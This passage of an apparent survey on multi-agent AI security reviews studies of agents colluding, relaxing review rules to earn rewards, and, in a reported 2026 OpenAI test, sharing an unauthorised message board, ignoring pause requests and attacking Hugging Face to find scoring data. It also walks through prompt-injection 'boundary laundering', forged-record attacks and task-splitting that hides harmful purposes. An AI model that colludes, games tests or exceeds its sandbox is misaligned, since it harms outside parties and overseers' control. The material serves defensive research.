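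Two defences worked in small tests. Giving every agent a trustworthy record of the colleague's availability cut acceptance of the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none. For the ticket problem, a monitoring model read the private channel and reported suspicious messages to the whole team, which reduced a coalition's advantage on GPT-5.4 mini from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which ticket, so it would also flag harmless coordination.

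### Feedback that rewards unchecked approval

Collusion can also develop over time without a secret coalition. In 2026, Shi, Zhang and Yang devised a game in which two agents complete separate tasks and then judge each other's work. An agent may accept the work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. The log runs to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rules require them to reject everything. Yet each verdict earns 10 points if it matches the work's true quality.

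Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PROVE* why agents stop following the rule. The model they tested completed its tasks correctly about 87% of the time, so accepting the other agent's work without the log earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. After a few episodes of being told that their rejections were wrong, agents write notes to themselves that relax the rule, then start accepting the work. Across ten models in the original study, both agents ended up accepting work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

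This is collusion in a looser sense than Nakamura and colleagues define, because the agents openly pursue the reward they were given. An attacker who controlled the feedback could deliberately create the same conditions, but neither Luo and colleagues nor the follow-up study below tested this.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asked whether the behaviour stops when its cause is removed. He used a shorter version of the game and saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes. He then resumed each history with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted work without the log.

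| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents learn this | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each such acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner for one agent, the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
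| New partner for one agent, the reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs with a new partner never colluded, but only because the newcomer always rejected work without the log. The agent that kept its memory still accepted such work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Unlike a self-copying prompt, the behaviour did not spread to the newcomer through conversation alone. When the reward continued, however, the newcomer learned from it, and the pair often began colluding again. Collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model, so mixing models offered little protection.

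Erasing only part of the memory often failed too. GPT-6 Luna stopped colluding when it lost the record of past conversations, but DeepSeek continued almost unchanged whichever part Cahyono removed. An operator who finds two agents colluding may therefore need to reset both completely. Letting the agents send complete logs was the most useful repair. With complete logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, which suggests they had not simply formed a habit of approving everything.

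These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because the experiment included only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. It was also impossible to satisfy the original rule without rejecting everything. Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and regards their persistence as the real problem.

### Training agents to wait for evidence

Penalising agents for accepting bad work seems an obvious solution, but Luo and colleagues show why it is unreliable. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty h for accepting faulty work. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting it without the log remains the better choice unless

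h > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 points at p = 0.87 and 36 points at p = 0.95. The incentive to skip checking therefore grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

Their method, PROVE, therefore rewards the evidence behind a verdict. During training, an agent with the complete log earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log loses 1 point for accepting the work and gets 0 for rejecting it, even if the work was good. The agents still see the original misleading feedback. The training also rewards them for completing their own tasks, because an earlier version without this reward made them worse at those tasks.

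After 192 training runs of six episodes each, Qwen3.6 27B's collusion rate in new ten-episode runs fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes. It completed 86.5% of its tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. The ten untrained models in the original study colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same sequences of tasks. Greater ability did not prevent collusion, as Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks of the ten and colluded in 82% of episodes.

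The training also worked when only one of the agents received it. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained partner still did so in 69%. So a single careful reviewer can prevent mutual approval without changing its partner's behaviour.

Training and testing used the same kind of game, although the result held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. They did not test PROVE against a hidden coalition goal or an attacker's persuasion. A dishonest agent could also send a forged log, because the reviewer has no original to compare it with. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can't rewrite, which would supply the evidence that PROVE trains agents to require.

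### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents colluded on a much larger scale during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that they coordinated through shared messages. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

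OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they could all use the same service for installing software, and some found they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. To get a passing score anyway, they sought data at Hugging Face that might reveal how the test was scored.

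Agents induced other agents to take part in these actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the actions, so this was not collusion induced by an outside attacker. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work from this coordinator directly or through others. Recruiters urged agents close to their computing limits to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks, for the benefit of the rest.

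Some agents treated a message from a peer as permission. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Others refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. Agents also ignored requests to pause, overwrote each other's work and disagreed over tactics, so the group was less orderly than the sprawling hierarchy described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

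The board did not verify who wrote a message, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature identified the agent that sent a message but did not give it authority to issue orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

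These agents acted on their plans, unlike agents that plan to collude but don't follow through. METR concludes that together the agents reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, so the investigators may have missed errors.

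The test also lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that the usual instructions and software around its public models could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of test. The incident shows that large-scale collusion is possible, but not how often agents collude in ordinary use.

OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication partly to training that taught models to work together through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised their own channels, and training sometimes reinforced this. The company is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

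## Autumn 2026: why individually secure agents can form an insecure system

A team of agents can cause harm even if the agents don't collude and each would pass a security test on its own. This complicates a promising defence against prompt injection, because that defence also divides a task between models.

### One model reads, another acts

A planted instruction can do little damage if the model that reads it has no dangerous tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applies this idea in a design with two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but it never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

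Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and, on the privileged model's instruction, displays it to the user. Because the privileged model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2, an instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but can't make the privileged model delete the user's mail.

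The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's output only if a program can check that it contains nothing unexpected, for instance by confirming that it is one category from a fixed list. In a related design that Willison described later, a separate sub-agent reads each file in a search and may answer only whether the file is relevant. An attacker who controls a file can still make it look relevant, but can't pass on an instruction through a yes-or-no answer.

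Willison called the dual-model proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake could let outside text reach the privileged model. Most systems with a supervisor and workers routinely feed one model's output into another, which the same article warned against because the output may carry an injected instruction.

### CaMeL

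In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant will then take exactly the steps the user wanted, but send the document to the attacker.

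The DeepMind team's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where data comes from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any outside text arrives. An interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value. Bob's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted. A security policy can then allow emails to known addresses and ask the user about any others.

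CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. They record a value's source and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave their holder permission to use something. The policies are CaMeL's weak point, because somebody has to write and maintain them, and users who are asked for approval too often start approving everything.

The fixed plan also provides control-flow integrity, a separate protection that needs no policies. Outside text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the privileged model didn't write.

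### Three protected agents and a planted instruction

In October 2026 Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether a team keeps this property if each member has it. They built a supervisor, a database agent that could run queries, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. Each was a complete CaMeL agent, with GPT-5.2 as both its privileged and its quarantined model. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an entry in the database asking for the same information to go to an outside email address. The attack then took five steps:

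1. The supervisor's privileged model wrote a plan to get the records from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and tell the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent ran one query. The result included the planted instruction, but the agent's privileged model never saw it.
3. The supervisor's quarantined model summarised the records, and the instruction survived in the summary. The supervisor's privileged model didn't see the summary, so its plan stayed the same.
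4. The supervisor's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking for a Slack message to Julie, and sent all of this to the notification agent as one piece of text.
5. The notification agent treated the text as its user's request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction there and wrote a plan with an extra step, an email to the attacker.

The data became an instruction in step 4. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. Triedman and colleagues had described something similar in workers' reports. Here, though, the supervisor's privileged model never read the hostile text, so it could not have rejected it. Each of the three agents kept to a plan based on what it had received as its user's request.

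A single CaMeL agent with the same tools would have passed the summary to the Slack tool as a value, and no privileged model would have read it. The attack works only because the recipient is another agent that takes instructions in plain language. This makes it what Yang and colleagues call a composition-induced failure, one that appears only when agents are combined. They distinguish such failures from those a team inherits from one of its members, and from existing failures that become more likely or more harmful when agents interact.

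Protecting each agent separately does stop some attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK system, in which planted text leads a database agent to open a private table. To open the table, the agent would have to add a step to its plan, which CaMeL prevents, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence, since an attack that works one time in 20 would still fail all five 77% of the time, but CaMeL's design is a separate reason to expect the attack to fail.

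### Why the protection doesn't add up

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about systems in which the agents form a tree and each agent calls the ones below it as tools. If such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted text, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it.

The proof assumes the agents are flexible in two ways. For any tool an agent has, there must be a request that makes it call that tool and return the result. For any two of its tools, there must be a request that makes it use one's output as the other's input. Agents below it count as tools, and the two tools may be the same.

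If the agent with the untrusted tool has another agent below it, some request will make it read the tool's output and include that output in an order to the lower agent. If it has an agent above it instead, the higher agent can call it once to get the text and again with that text in the new order. In either case, an agent receives untrusted text as part of its instructions, and its plan can depend on that text.

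This shows that an opening exists for at least one request, but not that such requests are common or that a model will obey the text it receives. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about flexibility. That assumption wouldn't hold for a team whose supervisor never put a worker's results into an order, but with ordinary text messages such a team couldn't look something up and then send it to somebody.

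### A separate channel for data

Multi-CaMeL, the solution Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits every order into a plain-language message and a set of named values. In the example, the message is an instruction to write to Julie on Slack, and the summary travels as a value. The notification agent's privileged model reads only the message, and its program fetches the value when it runs. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it preserves the record of each value's origin as the value moves between agents. In effect, this extends Willison's VAR1 from one assistant to several agents.

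To test the method, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against single agents, among two to four workers under a supervisor. With no attack and no defence, the five models did about as well on ordinary tasks in teams as alone, completing about 68% on average. The researchers then ran 949 combinations of task and planted instruction for each model and defence. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

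| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 69.1% | 0.0% / 53.6% | 0.0% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 86.6% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 78.4% | 0.5% / 38.1% | 0.0% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 76.3% | 0.4% / 42.3% | 0.0% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% / 27.8% | 0.0% / 13.4% | 0.0% / 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% / 67.6% | 0.2% / 44.1% | 0.0% / 35.5% |

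Putting CaMeL in each agent provided nearly all the protection, cutting the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. About nine attacks in 4,745 still succeeded, all through boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped these too. Boundary laundering may succeed more often in practice, because the attacks in this test came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker could write text specifically to survive a handover between agents.

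GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. Judging by this benchmark alone, adding a defence would make it about 21 percentage points less useful without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the result may depend on the attacks in the benchmark. In a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried.

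Claude Fable 5 lost less usefulness than the table suggests. It refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it mistook the benchmark for an attack. On the other 45 tasks, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The researchers describe the additional loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with CaMeL in each agent, as modest. That fits their second benchmark, on industrial maintenance, where the loss averaged 3.2 percentage points. It fits the table less well, since GPT-4.1 lost another 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro another 16.

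Most failures occurred because an agent had to finish its plan before seeing any data, a problem that ControlValve shares. Sometimes a worker couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones instead, and the supervisor's program continued without detecting the substitution.

Multi-CaMeL also doesn't check whether a value is true or safe to use. If a supplier's page contained a false address for the accounts office, the address would travel through the data channel and the executor would send the email there. Preventing this requires a policy on recipients, but the researchers tested their system without any policies. They acknowledge that the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, such as when an untrusted value only determines whether the program changes another value. The design covers trees of agents, so it doesn't yet apply to group chats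 or shared memory.

### Forged records and the weaker worker

The forged records that Wang and Mannby planted in Claude Code and Codex contained no instructions, so a defense that separates instructions from data would have had nothing to separate. The records changed the agents' beliefs rather than their actions. Of 180 cases, five forged documents fooled Claude Opus 5 in one when it read them itself, in 75 when a Claude Haiku 4.5 worker read them for it, and in none when an Opus 5 worker did.

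In a further control with no forged documents in the folder, delegation to the weaker worker caused no errors in 180 cases in either product. This rules out a simpler explanation, that answers get garbled when agents hand them over. The researchers also repeated the test with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and an archive of policies. The supervisor made no errors in 59 cases when it read the files itself, but 32 errors in 60 when it delegated.

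Delegation added fewer errors when the supervisor already failed alone. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the claim in the five forged documents in 99 of 180 cases when working alone and 122 when delegating. It accepted a forged correction notice almost every time in both setups. In Claude Code, delegation raised errors with the same notice from 31 to 128. Some attacks failed with or without delegation, including the explicit instructions to automated readers. Codex never accepted the false claim when several later documents merely repeated it.

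Wang and Mannby suggest that a supervisor that delegates no longer has an occasion to check. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched the folder itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The suggestion would explain why the attack failed in a code repository. They present it as a hypothesis, since delegation also changes what the supervisor is looking at. To test it, they would have to keep the delegation and either require the supervisor to look at the original record once or forbid it from doing so.

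Models also accepted a false report more often when it arrived as the result of a call to a worker (102 of 120 cases, or 85%) than when the same text arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39, or 46%). In a related comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the false claim from a peer but did accept it from a worker. Tests of how well an agent resists a persuasive peer may therefore underestimate how easily a worker's false report can mislead a supervisor.

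#### Whether the weakest agent decides

The paper's title describes a break that appears only in multi-agent systems, which is true only in comparison with the stronger model. Haiku 4.5 alone made even more errors than the team, so in the terms of Yang and colleagues, the team largely inherited a weakness from one of its members. A company makes its system less secure if it adds a Haiku worker to save money on Opus, but more secure if it puts an Opus supervisor over a lone Haiku agent.

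Wang and Mannby also report that errors increased steadily with weaker workers. In their own test software, workers weaker than the supervisor led to errors in 92 to 148 of 180 cases, compared with one to six for workers of equal strength. But the order among the weaker workers is less clear. Under the same Opus 4.6 supervisor, gpt-oss-20b caused 148 errors and GPT-3.5 Turbo 118, although gpt-oss-20b is much newer and generally more capable. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a worker spots forgeries.

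#### Passing an error on

In a separate simulation, an attacker tried to mislead a worker, which reported to an aggregator, the agent that writes the final answer. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. Wang and Mannby tested five models as aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. None made an error in 780 cases with an honest worker. With a worker under attack, they were wrong in 95% to 98% of cases. When the attack had fooled the worker, they repeated its error 751 times out of 757.

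These results are less alarming than they look, because the aggregators had only one report and nothing to compare it with. Even a careful model could do little except repeat the report or decline to answer. When given the source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 cases, even though the workers were still wrong. A more capable model without the source would probably have done no better than they did without it.

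Evidence also helped in the test with the folder of forged records. When the worker had to quote the original record, errors fell from 15 in 40 cases to three, but this effect was not clearly different from that of warning the supervisor.

### When no agent sees the purpose

A supervisor can also hide information from its workers. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the request itself is harmful. It compares a single GPT-4o agent with teams built in several frameworks, on four benchmarks. Three contain openly harmful tasks: running dangerous code, misusing websites and misusing other tools. The fourth adds a malicious instruction to a harmless request. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each system completed.

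| System | Code | Injected instruction | Websites | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Supervisor (Magentic-One) | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Supervisor (LangGraph) | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| Supervisor (OpenAI Agents) | 69.8% | 70.7% | not tested | 20.5% |
| No supervisor (Swarm) | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| No supervisor (LangGraph) | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

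Arora and colleagues emphasise that a supervisor doesn't make a system inherently safer. Their table supports this, but it doesn't show that teams are less safe either. Teams completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent in 12 of 19 comparisons. (One of these is doubtful, because the outcomes listed for OpenAI Agents on the last benchmark add up to 113%.)

Some teams did better because they refused more often. On the tool benchmark, the LangGraph supervisor immediately rejected 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 36.4% for the single agent. Other teams did better only because they were less competent. On the code benchmark, the LangGraph team without a supervisor tried and failed at 40.7% of the harmful tasks.

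Magentic-One's supervisor gives a worker one small action at a time, such as clicking a button, so the worker can't tell what the action is for. LangGraph's supervisor gives a worker a larger part of the task, which makes a harmful purpose easier to recognise. In the website tests, no agent objected in 66% of runs with Magentic-One and 30% of runs with LangGraph. The two frameworks also plan and arrange the model's input differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size of the orders.

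Magentic-One had other weaknesses. When its planner refused to write a plan, the software still called the workers, and on the tool benchmark a worker's refusal stopped 52% of the tasks. In rare cases, supervisors in all three frameworks also ignored a worker's refusal and gave the job to another worker. With Qwen3 30B, a small open model, planners refused far fewer of the same tasks, and most refusals came from workers. A team that is safe because of its planner may therefore become unsafe when its operator changes the model.

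Another comparison favours teams. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested attacks on AI trading systems and measured vulnerability at 60.1% to 82.2% for teams and 87.9% for a single agent. The teams' advantage depended on their layout and the model. With one Qwen model, a centrally controlled team was about as vulnerable as the single agent. Good returns without an attack did not predict robustness. A decentralised team earned the most, 12.3 percentage points more than buying and holding the same asset, but lost almost all of that advantage when attackers tampered with its data.

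### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can neglect safety even when nobody is attacking it and every agent knows the goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern across 12 tasks for simulated consultancies and software teams. The teams served business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Agents working on narrow parts of a task lost sight of the overall ethical limits, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

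In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated the cause. They compared one programming agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

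No design could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and a missed case meant a death. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

The teams caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A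 model's gap on one task therefore didn't predict its gap on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are slow to help. Programmers in the team tested their own parts but often didn't run the finished system. Even when they saw that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it because the fault was outside their assignment.

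The researchers measured this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On average across the models, the single agent's catch rate was 24.1 percentage points higher than the team's. Among runs alike in these three behaviours, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original gap.

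That doesn't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The researchers also told the model reading the transcripts how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share could be due to chance.

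Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped Mythos Preview considerably but not Opus 4.6. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 31.8 percentage points, to slightly above the single agent's level. In the recommender task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6.

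The study used only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic employees were among its authors. Both software tasks also forced a choice between safety and business goals, so a team that did worse on one goal would almost inevitably do better on the other. Still, the results suggest a way to attack such a team, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test it. An attacker could place a harmful change where two agents' assignments meet, so that neither agent considers it part of its job.

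### How exposure grows with more workers

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, argue that teams of agents face higher risk because they have more parts to attack and a failure in one part can spread to the rest. The paper gives no measurements, but a simple calculation shows how quickly the risk could grow.

Suppose five workers each read a hostile page, and each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled. The chance that none is fooled is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one is fooled is 41%. For n workers, each with a chance p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 65% for ten workers. If the supervisor catches half of the false reports, the chance that at least one gets through from five workers falls to 23%.

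The same formula applies to a single agent that reads all five pages, if each page has a 10% chance of fooling it. Splitting the work raises the risk only if it changes something else, for example by using weaker readers, hiding the evidence from the supervisor or adding new routes for an attack. In the system that Paul and Nandy used to test four defences, seven of the 14 kinds of injection travelled through messages between agents or through the supervisor's coordination. A single agent would not have faced these seven, but they were less effective than injections through tool outputs, which a single agent also faces.

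Yang and colleagues note that workers often share a model, instructions and sources, so it is also doubtful that they fail independently. If all five workers always fail together, the chance that at least one is fooled drops from 41% to 10%, but the chance that all five are fooled rises from one in 100,000 to 10%. Shared weaknesses therefore help a system that a single fooled worker can compromise, but they are a serious problem for one that relies on a majority vote, as the Byzantine generals do.

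The data from Wang and Mannby suggest that the answer is in between. With the five forged documents, Haiku 4.5 alone got 136 questions wrong, and the team with a Haiku worker got 57 of those same questions wrong, almost exactly the 56.7 expected if the two sets of errors were unrelated. So once an attacker has chosen a forgery, which questions a worker gets wrong may be largely a matter of chance. The choice of forgery matters far more, since the note signed by an archivist fooled the same model only 22 times.

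An attacker can try several forgeries and keep the best. If five independent workers each have a 10% chance of being fooled, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. The five forged documents fooled Haiku about 76% of the time, and at that rate the vote is wrong 90% of the time, which is worse than asking one worker.
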